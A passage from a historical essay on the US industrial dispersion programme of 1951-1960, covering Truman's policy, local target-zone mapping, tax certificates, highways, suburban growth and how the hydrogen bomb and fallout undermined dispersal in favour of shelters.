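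The policy left the old targets as they were. If a city's industry grew by 3 percent a year and every new plant went up outside the danger area, about a quarter of its industry would be outside after ten years. The industry inside would still be as large as in 1951, and one bomb would destroy as much of it as before. The new plants might also depend on the old ones for parts. The dispersed share could become large over several decades, but only if the rule stayed in force and firms did not keep rebuilding their old works on the same ground. The policy could not help much if war came soon, which was the danger that had prompted it. It also did not provide for withdrawing certificates already granted, so it came too late to influence the nearly $6 billion of investment that officials had approved by May.

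Another limit addressed the dispute between regions. Truman wrote that every part of the country had suitable sites in "local marketing areas" next to its existing cities and industrial districts. The Resources Board promised more bluntly in its booklet that no region would be built up at the expense of another. A Massachusetts firm could qualify without leaving the state. This removed the feature of the Rains amendment that had united the northern states against it.

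The concession did little to weaken protection against blast at the time. By the cube-root rule, a bomb would have had to be about 680 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki to cause structural damage to a brick factory ten miles away. But the concession left plants dependent on the city. A plant 15 miles outside Detroit might rely on the same railways, power stations and suppliers as the plants inside it, and many of its workers might still live in the city. A night attack could kill them and leave the plant standing. Brodie had wanted workers to move out with the essential industries. Truman's policy did not address where they would live and offered no money for houses, schools or sewers. The board sensibly advised firms to look for sites with more than one form of transport and an alternative source of power, but this did not protect workers who lived in the city.

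A third limit was that the government would persuade and reward firms but not order them to move. Galison lists this among the programme's founding principles, under which state and local governments would take the initiative with private industry, while Washington encouraged them and gave technical guidance. According to the booklet, firms that dispersed would also have better conditions for workers and higher output away from congested streets. This was Augur's argument that dispersal would pay for itself, though the offer of tax relief suggests that officials did not rely on it alone.

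Making dispersal voluntary addressed the fear of federal control, which Wirth had thought would have to be nearly total for dispersal to work. But it gave the government no leverage over a firm that didn't need its help, and such a firm could still build in the centre of Pittsburgh. Relying on local initiative was also a problem, because a mayor who sent a new factory 15 miles out often lost its taxes to another county. The officials best placed to start a dispersal plan could therefore be the ones with the most to lose from it.

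### The reaction in Washington

These concessions did not satisfy the northern members at first. Joe Martin of Massachusetts, the Republican leader in the House, complained that if the president could flout the will of Congress, its members might as well go home. His complaint was stronger politically than legally. The House had just refused to make defence plants move, and the president had now tied valuable benefits to where firms built. But the House had not forbidden this, and Congress had already given the executive wide discretion over materials and loans and, under separate tax law, over certificates. Truman had also left out the forced move to other regions that the coalition had fought.

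Theodore Francis Green, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, objected on military grounds, arguing that compact industrial areas were easier to defend than scattered plants. Brodie had accepted that dispersal made active defence harder, and the Soviets had so few bombs in 1951 that each bomber shot down might have saved a city. But the cities would need defending with or without new factories, because millions of people lived there. A scattered plant too small to be worth a bomb would not need its own fighters and guns. Green's argument applied best to large isolated works, which were valuable enough to attack and too far apart to defend together.

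TIME reported that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts was the only eastern member of Congress who spoke well of the order. Lodge had served in the Army and said he knew from that experience that such dispersal brought greater safety. His support is weak evidence that security could outweigh local interest, because the order let Massachusetts keep its factories.

Business leaders and state representatives came to Washington on 7 September to find out what the policy meant for them. Jack Small, chairman of the Munitions Board, which planned military supply, told them that an all-out attack could come at any moment, by intention or by accident. "Space is the one thing that really works," he said. Galison recounts that the discussion soon turned to profits. Delegates from Alabama and Louisiana asked how dispersal would bring industry to their states and away from the Northeast. Industrialists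 asked how much compulsion to expect. Officials assured them that the government did not mean to hurt business, reduce productivity or cut firms off from their labour supply, and that plants would disperse within their own marketing areas. A Pittsburgh manufacturer could therefore qualify with a site 20 miles outside Pittsburgh, and the policy gave it no extra reason to consider Alabama.

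## How the dispersion programme worked and what it moved, 1951–1957

Truman's policy of August 1951 favoured dispersed plants but did not define the places they had to avoid. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Industrial dispersion guidebook for communities* (1952), a 22-page handbook, supplied the definition. The department left it to local people in every community, and above all in the 168 largest metropolitan areas, to map which parts of their own city an enemy would want to bomb. Seattle's chamber of commerce and planning commissions had already formed a task force for this purpose, and the National Security Resources Board based its 1951 booklet on their work.

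### Drawing a target zone

A local committee began with a government list of industries that mattered in war, including steel, engines, aircraft, ordnance and industrial chemicals. As Galison describes the procedure, the committee plotted every plant in those industries that had more than 100 workers on its busiest shift. It then moved a transparent four-mile circle, representing the area one atomic bomb would destroy, across a map drawn at one inch to the mile. Wherever the circle contained 16,000 of these workers, the committee marked its centre. Lines joining the centres enclosed a "highly industrialized section".

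The committee used census figures in the same way to map a "densely populated section", marking the centre of any circle that held 200,000 residents. The two sections together formed the target zone, the area with enough industry or population to be worth an atomic bomb. The committee then drew a line ten miles outside the zone, and firms could build beyond it.

Galison gives the circle a diameter of four miles in the main text but a radius of four miles in the captions. A circle four miles across covers 12.6 square miles, so 200,000 residents would mean about 15,900 people per square mile, close to Boston's average density in 1950. A circle with a four-mile radius covers 50 square miles, so the same population would mean only about 4,000 people per square mile, a little less than the average in Los Angeles. If the radius is four miles, many more mid-sized cities would have had target zones.

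The smaller circle, with a radius of two miles, fits the physics better. By the cube-root rule, a bomb about five times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki would damage brick factories out to two miles. Damage out to four miles would take a bomb about 44 times as powerful as Nagasaki's, and no country had tested one that size before November 1952. The circle could still have been larger if it also allowed for bad aim, but a four-inch circle on a one-inch map would ordinarily be four inches across, or four miles on the ground.

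The boundary of the target zone ran through the centres of the circles, where an attacker would aim. The ten miles were therefore measured from the outermost likely explosion and included some crowded districts just beyond the boundary. New plants also had to be far enough apart not to create a second target zone. Fifteen plants of 1,000 workers each could share a dispersed district, but a works the size of Ford's River Rouge, which employed tens of thousands, would have been a target zone by itself.

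These thresholds were looser than the 1948 advice, which had recommended towns of fewer than 50,000 people. A town of 100,000 with little defence industry now fell outside the definition. That made sense if the Soviet Union had few bombs and would use them on the largest cities. But an attacker with more bombs can hit smaller targets, so the thresholds should have fallen each year as the Soviet stock grew.

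Around a target zone five miles in radius, the ten-mile margin meant that a firm had to stay outside a circle 30 miles across, an area of about 700 square miles.

The Resources Board's standards allowed a shorter distance where hills or protective construction gave extra shelter, and local committees could add their own standards. A firm that wanted a certificate of necessity, which let it write off a plant in five years, attached the maps to its application.

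### What the take-up figures measure

By late 1955 the Commerce Department had approved about 58 of these surveys, according to a trade magazine article that Galison cites. That was about a third of the number of metropolitan areas the department had singled out, and other areas were still preparing theirs. An approved survey was only a map. It did not commit anyone to build anything, and it did not affect the factories already inside the zone.

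Galison gives a much larger figure for the same period, reporting that projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief under the programme by mid-June 1955. This looks like a total for all certificates since 1950, because officials had already approved nearly $6 billion by May 1951, before there was a dispersion policy. Certificates also went to railways for freight cars and to power companies for generating plant, for which a dispersed factory site was hardly relevant. Officials could also still use the word "practicable" to certify an extension to an old factory in the middle of a city.

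Even a count of certified plants outside the ten-mile lines would not measure what the policy did. The investment it moved, M, is

M = C × (p₁ − p₀)

where C is the value of the projects that came under the policy, p₁ is the share that went to dispersed sites, and p₀ is the share that would have gone there anyway. Suppose that C was $24 billion, that half of it went to dispersed sites, and that 40 percent would have done so without the policy. The policy then moved $2.4 billion, less than a tenth of the headline figure. If p₀ was also half, it moved nothing. Galison gives neither share, and no count of certificates could supply p₀.

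U.S. Steel, for example, broke ground on its Fairless Works in March 1951, five months before Truman issued his dispersion policy. The riverside site, about 25 miles from the centre of Philadelphia, suited ships bringing in foreign ore. A list of new defence-related plants outside big cities might well include the works, even though the policy could not have influenced its location.

If the programme never refused an application, it probably changed few decisions, but Galison does not say how many were refused. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Report of the Secretary of Commerce* (1957) describes the programme but does not give the number of plants moved, applications refused, or exemptions granted. It does report that in the year to June 1957 the department's Office of Area Development helped more than 500 private and governmental organisations with questions of plant location.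 Security from atomic attack was one of several topics, along with zoning and industrial parks.

By then the office's main job had changed to handling requests from places with high unemployment. About half of the 300 communities that asked for its technical help that year had a surplus of labour. This work could conflict with dispersal, since some of the places that had lost jobs were old industrial centres such as Detroit, one of the most obvious targets in the country. Two years earlier, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Report of the Secretary of Commerce* (1955) records, the department's area development staff had worked with the city on an exhibition to help firms there find new products. Some 2,500 firms attended.

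Industry leaders in the mid-1950s still described their industries as concentrated. Ben Moreell, a retired admiral who ran the steelmaker Jones & Laughlin, said in May 1954 that ten of the new hydrogen bombs could destroy three quarters of American steelmaking capacity. An advisory council he sat on wanted to disperse a quarter of that capacity, at a cost of about $10 billion. In September 1955 Neil Hurley, a Jesuit, pointed out in Chemical and Engineering News that two thirds of the workers who made industrial chemicals lived in ten states.

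Hurley's figure is a poor test of the policy, which included a promise not to move industry between regions. Every chemical plant in New Jersey could have moved 15 miles without changing the figure. Moreell's proposal is better evidence, because the steel industry would have had less reason to ask for another $10 billion, a third of the value of everything certified by 1955, if the certificates had been dispersing steel at a useful rate.

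Firms still often built new defence plants in less congested areas, as History News Network's *Three Cheers for the Suburbs at a Time of Terror* notes. But the American Planning Association's *Impact of Large Industries on Small Communities*, written during the Korean emergency, describes industry as having been deconcentrating "for some time" before the government officially recognised and encouraged the trend.

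Firms already had ordinary reasons to leave the cities. Marcel De Meirleir's 1950 study of an industrial district west of central Chicago listed nine reasons why manufacturers wanted to leave, and the American Planning Association's *Industrial Renewal Research* uses it to show how obsolete buildings and surroundings contributed. Single-storey factories with assembly lines and lorry docks needed more land than a city block could offer. The historian Thomas Sugrue counts 25 plants that the three big carmakers built around Detroit between 1947 and 1958, all in the suburbs and most more than 15 miles from the city centre. The first four of those years came before the policy. With so much movement already under way, p₀ was probably high and the policy's own contribution small.

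### Where the government did its own building

The clearest cases of dispersal under the policy were federal offices, because the government did not have to persuade anyone else to move. Truman's effort to disperse federal buildings failed, according to History News Network. But *Effectiveness of Some Civil Defense Actions in Protecting Urban Populations* (1956), an Operations Research Office study for the Army, records that by December 1956 several agencies that needed new headquarters had chosen sites outside central Washington. The National Security Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission decided first, followed by the Central Intelligence Agency, the Weather Bureau, the Bureau of Standards and the Coast and Geodetic Survey.

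Each agency head decided separately, and the State Department planned to build in the core. The CIA's new site at Langley was about seven miles from the White House, inside the ten-mile line. Agencies also needed more space, as the carmakers did, so security was not the only reason to move. But the Atomic Energy Commission could have found a roomy site much closer than Germantown, Maryland, more than 20 miles out, so security concerns probably did determine where some thousands of people worked.

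The government could also disperse factories by building them. During the Second World War, federal agencies paid for large plants that they placed outside the main urban centres, partly for security. The economists Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum compared the counties that received such plants with similar counties that did not. The plants brought a lasting increase in well-paid manufacturing jobs, and men born in those counties before the war earned about 2.5 percent more a year as adults.

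That is good evidence that a government can change where industry is located for decades if it builds the plants and chooses the sites. It is much weaker evidence that the 1951 programme could do the same, since that programme mostly attached a condition to a tax concession.

### Project East River

Washington soon received advice that the programme was too weak. The advice came from Project East River, a civil defence study that the government commissioned from Associated Universities, which ran Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physics Today's *Project East River Report Criticizes Civil Defense* reports that 88 scientists, educators, businessmen and government experts worked on the study for 18 months and produced about 1,000 pages. Associated Universities published a third of them in January 1953, and the rest stayed top secret.

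For its example, the group imagined a Hiroshima-type bomb exploding at 2 a.m. above 260 acres of Manhattan beside the East River, between 59th and 72nd Streets, where 35,000 people lived. Using records of the age, structure and flammability of individual buildings, it tried to estimate how many residents would be casualties, what radiation they would receive and whether a firestorm would start. Most of the calculation relied on figures from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. At more than 80,000 people per square mile, the district was far denser than almost any other in the country, so the results were a poor guide to a typical city.

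To promote dispersal, the group wanted the federal government to encourage growth beyond the existing suburbs. It proposed federal loans and grants for schools, streets, water and sewers in satellite towns, help with roads linking those towns to the city, rent subsidies for small businesses and tax relief for new building in outlying areas. Firms would have to disperse to qualify for federal insurance against war damage. The government would also subsidise ring roads, such as Route 128 around Boston, and try to place defence industry along them.

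These proposals would have supplied the homes and services missing from Truman's policy, but at a much higher cost and without the pretence that dispersal would pay for itself.

Route 128, one of the group's examples, fitted its aims badly. The road runs roughly ten miles from the centre of Boston, but the dispersal line lay ten miles beyond the edge of a target zone several miles wide, so much of the road was inside the line. A row of plants along a new highway could also become a target. The group warned against letting new centres form, but firms had good reason to cluster at the junctions, where deliveries were quick and workers could reach them by car.

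In 1955, members of the project found little progress in making cities less vulnerable and admitted that they had underestimated the political and economic obstacles. The planner Oscar Sutermeister, who still favoured dispersal, quoted this verdict in an Operations Research Office annex. He conceded that critics had a powerful argument that the government control needed for dispersal might take away, before any war, the freedom the country meant to defend. Wirth had raised the same difficulty ten years earlier.

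### Milwaukee

Sutermeister knew the obstacles first-hand from Milwaukee, which had an unusually keen mayor, Frank Zeidler, a Socialist who helped to set up a civil defence committee in 1948. The city recruited more than 3,000 volunteer block wardens. In 1950 and 1951 its planners also tried to start a satellite city in neighbouring Waukesha County but failed, according to the Encyclopedia of Milwaukee's *Civil Defense*.

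In December 1953 President Eisenhower told about 200 mayors at the White House that cities were now principal targets and on the front line. Zeidler then arranged to meet the governor of Wisconsin and other mayors in the state. They agreed that they needed evacuation plans immediately and a longer-term plan for dispersing Milwaukee.

Sutermeister delivered the study in May 1954. It had three aims: to stop the centre from becoming a more valuable target, to steer new growth to outlying areas, and to reduce the value of what already stood in the centre. To meet the first aim, the city would forbid new building in the core except to replace existing structures. Zoning would push development outwards and keep bands of open land between settlements. New plants would go to sites deliberately kept away from the main radial and ring roads, so that they would not attract other plants.

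This last idea was sounder as defence than East River's ring roads, but it made much less business sense because manufacturers would have had to choose sites for their poor access. The study also called for new school districts, new kinds of local government and a different tax structure. Its author expected some of the measures to reach the Supreme Court before everyone accepted them.

The ban on building downtown would have cost Milwaukee most. The city depended on property taxes, and it would have had to turn away offices and factories, which would have been built elsewhere. Waukesha County begins only about eight miles west of the city centre, so a plant ten miles beyond the target zone in that direction would have paid its local taxes there.

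Zeidler's government could also share in suburban growth by annexing land. Hayes's *Master Planners* describes how the city expanded aggressively during Zeidler's twelve years in office and how some suburban towns fought it. Milwaukee nearly doubled its area in the 1950s. Annexation served ordinary civic purposes, but it gave the suburbs a reason to distrust any regional plan that came from the city. Dispersal by local initiative was hard even under a mayor who believed in it, so a less committed city was unlikely to do better.

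### The interstate highways

The highways are the most familiar physical legacy that writers attribute to the fear of atomic attack. Defence was part of the official case for them. In July 1954 Vice President Nixon read the state governors a speech by Eisenhower that listed the old network's faults, the last of which was its inadequacy "should an atomic war come". Highway designers consulted civil defence agencies, and military planners wanted routes that would bypass cities and remain usable after an attack. In 1956 Congress provided about $25 billion for what became the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways.

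The plan for interstate highways predated the atomic bomb. Franklin Roosevelt had promoted such roads in the 1930s, partly to create jobs. The Bureau of Public Roads studied them in 1938, and another official report appeared in 1943. When Congress authorised an interstate system in 1944, it listed service to "the national defense" among the purposes. The phrase then meant moving troops and supplies. Eisenhower had felt that need since 1919, when he travelled with a military convoy that took 62 days to cross the country. He had also seen the value of the autobahns in Germany.

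The House votes also suggest that atomic defence was not the deciding reason. The House rejected highway bills in the summer of 1955, although the Soviet threat was as grave then as a year later. The dispute was about money, and the House passed a bill by a huge majority in 1956 after its members agreed on new fuel and vehicle taxes to pay for the roads. The defence argument may have made it easier for some members to vote for a large federal programme, but it had not been enough to pass a bill in 1955.

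The case for using the roads for evacuation, their most direct civil defence use, was also weak. The Operations Research Office compared the capacity of the roads out of six cities with the warning time expected before a bomber attack. Dayton, Ohio, was the only one whose population could drive out in time, and that estimate did not allow for breakdowns or panic. The office's analysts thought new radial roads would come too late, because missiles would soon cut the warning time to almost nothing.

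Whatever the reason for building them, the highways moved people out of the cities. Between 1950 and 1990 the combined population of American central cities fell by 17 percent, while that of their metropolitan areas grew by 72 percent. In *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (2007), the economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow tried to isolate the effect of the roads. Engineers may have built more roads where people were already leaving, which would make a simple comparison misleading. He therefore used the routes in a 1947 plan, which planners had drawn to connect distant cities rather than to serve commuters.

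On that basis, each new highway through a central city reduced its population by about 18 percent. Without the interstate system, the central cities as a group would have grown by about 8 percent. The estimate assumes that the 1947 planners did not choose cities that were going to decline anyway. That assumption is plausible but impossible to prove.

These roads led into the centre, so people could live outside the city and drive to work in it, whereas defence planners had wanted the jobs to leave as well. The routes came from a plan that long predated the dispersion policy, so most of the effect would probably have occurred without any atomic threat. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 1957 report recorded $1,036 million of federal money going into highway construction in a single year, while it listed dispersal as a subject on which the department's staff gave advice.

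### Did fear of the bomb build the suburbs?

Several historians have argued that defence policy shaped the suburbs more broadly. The geographer Matthew Farish argues in *Disaster and decentralization* that schemes to reduce the danger from nuclear attack contributed in "subtle yet pervasive ways" to talk of urban decline, and so to changes in the cities. Kathleen Tobin's article in *Cold War History* discusses the suburbs of the 1950s as civil defence. Smith (2010) goes further than Farish and treats defence as an overlooked reason for the "effective abandonment of cities".

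Galison's claim is more careful, because he accepts that other forces were already pushing people outwards. In his account, defence gave the movement a patriotic reason, made it part of routine planning and paid for it with billions of dollars in tax relief. The first two points are persuasive, since hundreds of officials and executives did learn to draw bomb circles on their own towns. The third is weaker, because the tax certificates went mainly to plants that the armed forces wanted regardless of location.

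At the other extreme, Market Urbanism's *Terrorism and cities, then and now* (2011) calls the threat of nuclear war a minor footnote in the history of American decentralisation. It relies on the historian Robert Fogelson, who wrote that fear of atomic war strengthened an existing belief that the central business district had outlived its usefulness.

The timing supports the sceptics, because the suburbs were already growing quickly before the dispersion policy began in 1951. Between 1940 and 1950 the population of metropolitan areas grew by about 35 percent outside the central cities and about 14 percent inside them. Few homes were built during the Depression and the war, so millions of returning servicemen and their families needed housing. The Federal Housing Administration had insured mortgages since 1934, and a 1944 law gave veterans loans on easy terms. Builders started nearly two million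 homes in 1950. The number of cars on the road doubled between 1945 and 1955.

Each of these would have sent families to the suburbs even without atomic bombs. *Duct Tape Nation*, in Harvard Design Magazine, points out that an alliance of carmakers, oil companies, road builders, homebuilders and estate agents pressed for the same result, and that the state subsidised home ownership almost exclusively for white families during the decisive years.

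Race also drove white residents out of cities more directly. The economist Leah Boustan estimated that each black migrant who arrived from the South in northern and western cities between 1940 and 1970 led 2.7 white residents to leave. Some left because housing had become more expensive or local taxes had changed, and many because they did not want black neighbours, all of which were reasons to leave whether or not they feared the city would be bombed.

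Fear could still have added to the other reasons for leaving. A family choosing between two houses may have preferred the one further from the steelworks, and no census would record why. But strong fear should also have affected where people moved, and Americans moved mostly to continuous suburbs, not to the separate towns that defence planners wanted. Builders built where roads, sewers and mortgages were available, and left few of the gaps that the bomb circles required.

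At House subcommittee hearings on civil defence in March 1960, officials were still arguing about what had moved. Leo Hoegh, the director of civil defence and a former governor of Iowa, cited new industry in Iowa as a sign that dispersal was under way. Chet Holifield, a congressman from California, replied that there had been "no dispersal", only growth, and that none of the industrial centres had shrunk (quoted in Ptak 2015).

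Holifield was right that a new factory in Iowa removed nothing from Detroit. But the census of 1 April 1960, taken within days of the hearing, showed that Detroit had lost almost 10 percent of its residents since 1950, and Boston and St. Louis about 13 percent each. Milwaukee had gained more than 100,000, largely by annexing land. Many who left the shrinking cities had moved only to nearby suburbs, inside the ten-mile line.

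## Why the hydrogen bomb ended general dispersal, 1952–1960

Officials had drawn the ten-mile line with atomic bombs in mind. On 1 November 1952, fifteen months after Truman issued his dispersion policy, the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb. It released about ten megatons, roughly 500 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb.

By July 1952, two economists at RAND, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the Air Force, had already assessed what such a weapon would mean for plans to spread out American cities. Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, and his colleague William Capron concluded in *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense* (1952) that general dispersal was not feasible and probably would not make the country much safer. They called the study preliminary and most of its numbers approximate.

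### From a point to an area

Hitch and Capron considered bombs of up to 25 megatons. A companion RAND study estimated that a 25-megaton bomb would collapse all housing within seven miles, more than the width of most cities.

Two towns built to the government's 1948 standard would each cover five square miles, with their centres ten miles apart. A bomb bursting midway between them would be five miles from each centre and about 6.3 miles from the far edge of each town, so it would flatten the housing in both. Some sturdy factories might survive, because by the cube-root rule the pressure needed to destroy reinforced concrete buildings would reach only about 4.4 miles. Hitch and Capron doubted that this would matter much, since the factories would have lost their workers, power and water.

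The ten-mile line gave factories too little protection as well, because a 25-megaton bomb could damage brick buildings about 12 miles away.

Attackers also no longer needed to aim well. Hitch and Capron calculated that, when half the bombs miss by more than 8,000 feet, a 150-kiloton atomic bomb has a 5 percent chance of destroying a very strong target and a 25-megaton bomb has an 83 percent chance. Until then, both bombers' errors and distance from other targets had protected small isolated plants.

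Their estimates of deaths show how a bigger bomb could cancel the benefit of a spread-out city. They compared attacks on the largest cities of both countries, assuming no warning, shelters or evacuation. Fifty bombs of five megatons would kill 22 to 23 million people in each country. American urban areas held far more people, but they were less dense because cars had let people move to the suburbs. With fifty 25-megaton bombs, Soviet deaths rose by only an eighth, to 25 million, while American deaths rose by half, to 34 million, because the larger bombs reached many suburbs that the smaller ones had spared.

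Hitch and Capron did not offer these figures as forecasts. They doubted the Soviet Union could yet deliver such an attack, because its only long-range bomber in service could not lift the heavier hydrogen bombs they expected. But they thought the Soviet Union would solve that problem, because it would need so few bombs. They estimated that fifteen 25-megaton bombs would kill about as many Americans as 250 large atomic bombs.

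### RAND's case against moving everything

The first objection to general dispersal was its cost. Hitch and Capron estimated that the country could have a new, dispersed economy by 1960 if it spent its entire surplus over current consumption on building it, including the money then going into new weapons. The new economy would be somewhat smaller than the old one, and the country could do nothing else of importance in the meantime.

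They did not show their working, but a rough check shows the scale. Households consumed about 60 percent of American output in 1952, which left a little under $150 billion a year for investment and government, or more than $1.1 trillion over eight years. Some of this was not available, because the government still had to run courts and schools, but even half would be twice the estimated cost of the Chicago plan of 1946, which was about $270 billion at 1952 prices. Much of the gap is probably due to scope, since Klein had assumed that firms would take their machinery with them, while Hitch and Capron described "building most of the United States in a different place".

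The money might also buy little protection, because the attacker could choose new targets after the defender had finished building. If the United States spent ten years dispersing its cities, the Soviet Union could attack basic industries instead. About 42 plants made 80 percent of the country's steel ingots, about a dozen made all its aluminium, and fewer than ten made nearly all its aircraft engines. Moving homes and shops out of the cities might leave most of those plants in place. If the government dispersed the plants instead, the cities and their inhabitants would remain almost as vulnerable as before.

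A country could in principle disperse both, but the attacker could then build more bombs and aircraft, which Hitch and Capron expected to be cheap. They thought the Soviet Union could easily stay ahead of an opponent that only dispersed.

Hitch and Capron also saw only two ways to bring about general dispersal, and considered both unacceptable. Washington could decide the location and size of every plant, which was much the same total control Wirth had described at Chicago. Or the government could frighten people into moving on their own. They doubted this would work, and feared "inefficient, damaging, irrational action" if it did.

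Timing made this harder. They expected the Soviet threat in about five years, and thought that every defence they considered, including dispersal, would take at least five years to become effective even if the country started immediately. The government would therefore have to commit itself before it knew how large the enemy's bombs would be. The forecast of the threat was reasonable, since the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of more than a megaton in November 1955, though it took longer to acquire a large force that could reach the United States.

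Hitch and Capron called a strong bomber force the country's most essential defence, which suited the Air Force, RAND's main customer. But their argument about cheap bombs does not depend on the Air Force's interests. The unsigned Chicago memorandum of 1946 had made much the same argument in support of world government.

They still supported some kinds of dispersal. They wanted the armed forces to spread out their bases, and thought a military stockpile would protect the country's ability to fight more reliably than moving its factories would. They also advised the government to stop resisting the growth of suburbs, questioned building huge apartment blocks in city centres, and suggested using public housing and insurance rates to encourage movement outward. They saw Truman's policy as another way to encourage it. Such measures would give some protection, but not much within ten years.

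### How many sites would be enough

A short formula makes the argument about cheap bombs more exact. If a country can tolerate losing a fraction f of its sites, the number of sites it needs, N, is

N = (k × b × p) / f

where b is the number of bombers the enemy sends, p is the share that reach their targets, and k is the number of sites lost to each bomb that arrives. The formula assumes that each bomber carries one bomb, that the sites are equally valuable, and that the attacker never wastes two bombs on the same place.

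The following numbers are an illustration, except for p. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, estimated in 1951 that about 70 percent of attacking bombers would get through. Suppose the enemy sends 100 bombers, each arriving bomb destroys one site, and the country can afford to lose a quarter of its sites. It then needs

1 × 100 × 0.7 / 0.25 = 280 sites

If the enemy builds ten more bombers, the country needs 28 more sites. If larger bombs destroy two sites each, as in the example of the two towns, the country needs 560 sites.

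The defender must therefore build 2.8 more sites for each bomber the attacker adds. Suppose a bomber and its bomb cost $10 million, somewhat more than the United States paid for a B-52 alone in the late 1950s. The defender then spends less than the attacker only if each new site costs less than about $3.6 million. That would pay for a small factory or an airstrip, but not for a steelworks or a town. At $50 million a site, the defender would spend $14 for every dollar the attacker spent.

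The defender could improve these odds by shooting down more bombers. If only 35 percent got through, the country would need 140 sites instead of 280. Hitch and Capron therefore treated dispersal and active defence as complements. They thought even $10 billion a year for air defence, about 3 percent of national output, might be worthwhile. But they recognised that scattering sites would give the fighters and guns more places to protect, so p might rise as N rose.

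Wider spacing could bring k back down to one. A 25-megaton bomb could flatten housing in two towns at once unless their nearest edges were more than 14 miles apart. But if the attacker developed a larger bomb after the towns were built, they would again be too close together.

### The steel industry's estimate

Admiral Moreell claimed that ten hydrogen bombs could destroy three quarters of American steelmaking capacity, and his advisory council had a $10 billion plan to disperse a quarter of that capacity. We can use these figures to test the case for dispersal on an actual industry.

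The estimate of ten bombs was probably too low for the weapons of the time. The map published with his article of May 1954, which Galison reproduces, has circles with a 25-mile radius around the main steel districts. By the cube-root rule, a bomb would need a yield of more than 200 megatons to cause structural damage to brick factories that far away. The largest American test, two months before the article appeared, had a yield of 15 megatons. With the seven-mile radius that Hitch and Capron used for housing, an attacker would have needed more than ten bombs, though probably fewer than one for each of the 42 largest plants. An air force that could deliver ten bombs might well be able to deliver thirty a few years later.

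If the council had moved all the dispersed capacity out of the ten districts on the map, ten bombs would have destroyed half the industry instead of three quarters. To destroy the dispersed quarter too, the attacker would have had to find and bomb the new plants. Suppose the $10 billion had paid for 100 of them, a generous number for a quarter of an industry in which 60 plants produced 90 percent of the output. If 70 percent of bombers got through, the attacker would have needed about 143 more bombers. At $10 million each, they would have cost $1.4 billion, a seventh of what the steel industry would have spent.

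The new plants would also have cost more to run. The council wanted to split production among single-function plants, each with at least three ways of shipping its products. Steelmakers normally put furnaces and rolling mills side by side so that they could move the metal while it was hot. With separate plants, they would have had to reheat it and pay for extra freight. The plants would also have depended on railways and roads, as Germany's scattered aircraft factories had. Having three forms of transport would have reduced the risk from this dependence, but at additional expense.

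Moreell wanted similar measures in rubber, copper, glass, aluminium, textiles, cars and electrical goods, so the $10 billion was only a first instalment. Hitch and Capron thought conventional blast shelters for everyone in the country's major cities would cost about half that amount.

### Fallout, evacuation and shelters

The 15-megaton test took place at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an essay on the early hydrogen bomb tests, recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission called it a "routine atomic test" and ordered its task force to reveal nothing. The order did not reach Kwajalein, 176 miles away, where a marine corporal saw the sky turn bright orange and heard a loud rumbling ten or fifteen minutes later.

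The explosion also sucked up pulverised coral, which became radioactive and fell back to earth downwind. This fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat more than 80 miles away. In February 1955 the commission announced that the fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have needed to leave quickly or take shelter to survive. That is about 45 times the area of a circle with a seven-mile radius.

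Fallout weakened the case for general dispersal because distance from a target no longer guaranteed safety. A factory 15 miles upwind of a bombed city might receive very little radiation, while a town 100 miles downwind might receive a deadly dose. Nobody choosing a factory site in 1955 could know which way the wind would blow on the day of an attack. Fallout from an attack on remote air bases could also contaminate small towns that were not worth bombing themselves.

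Civil defence officials had meanwhile turned to evacuation, which would disperse people for a few days without relocating the city. They liked it because it used existing roads and did not require firms to give up the advantages of a central location. Hitch and Capron had urged the government to reconsider evacuation, especially for children, old people and others outside the workforce. They pointed out that an enemy might strike only a few cities first, which would give people elsewhere time to leave.

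An orderly departure still needed hours of warning. The Operations Research Office had found that only one city out of six could be evacuated before a bomber attack. Fallout was another difficulty, since a car gives little protection against radiation and a family might drive into the contaminated area. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, which would take about half an hour to reach an American city. Evacuation could still be useful in a crisis that built up over days, but not after a missile launch.

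Shelters needed less warning. Hitch and Capron estimated that conventional communal blast shelters would cost about $150 a person, or $5 billion for the population of the major cities. They estimated that the shelters would reduce deaths from a five-megaton bomb by a third if people had enough warning to reach them, but those from a 25-megaton bomb by less than 10 percent. In densely built districts, fires above the shelters could heat them enough to kill the people inside.

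A shelter against fallout alone was simpler. It needed thick walls or earth to absorb radiation, and enough supplies to last until the radiation faded. Many existing basements could serve. Such a shelter would not save anyone close to the explosion, but it could save people across the much larger area downwind.

In 1958 the US government adopted a national shelter policy and merged its agencies for civil defence and industrial mobilisation into one office under Leo Hoegh. The policy described fallout shelters as "the best single non-military defense measure" for protecting the greatest number of people, as Hoegh quoted it in a paper for a White House conference in January 1960 (*Letter to Allen W. Dulles from Hubert R. Gallagher*). The government offered advice and prototypes but left householders and local governments to build most of the shelters.

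Shelters avoided most of the losses that had made dispersal unpopular. A family could dig one without changing jobs, and a city could stock its basements without losing taxpayers. Shelters did not protect factories, but by then the government had largely stopped trying to preserve industry for a long war and was trying to keep people alive through a short one.

### The order that stayed on the books

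The dispersion policy faded as the government lost its means of enforcing it. Most controls on steel, copper and aluminium ended in 1953, so a firm no longer needed official approval to get building materials. Congress restricted the tax certificates in 1957 and allowed no new ones after 1959. Federal contracts remained, but the armed forces bought mostly from firms that already had plants.

Officials also struggled to agree on the size of bomb they were planning for. In April 1955 the Office of Defense Mobilization asked the Atomic Energy Commission to release a yield figure of 60 megatons as the basis for assessing vulnerability, so that it could plan the dispersion of industry. A commission paper noted that the government knew little about the largest weapon the Soviet Union could deliver, and proposed an interdepartmental committee to settle on a reasonable figure.

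By the cube-root rule, a 60-megaton bomb would collapse housing out to more than nine miles and damage brick factories out to about 16. A firm that had followed the ten-mile rule in 1952 and built just beyond the line would have been too close. The government could hardly ask it to move again, and other firms had good reason to wonder whether a new minimum distance would last any longer.

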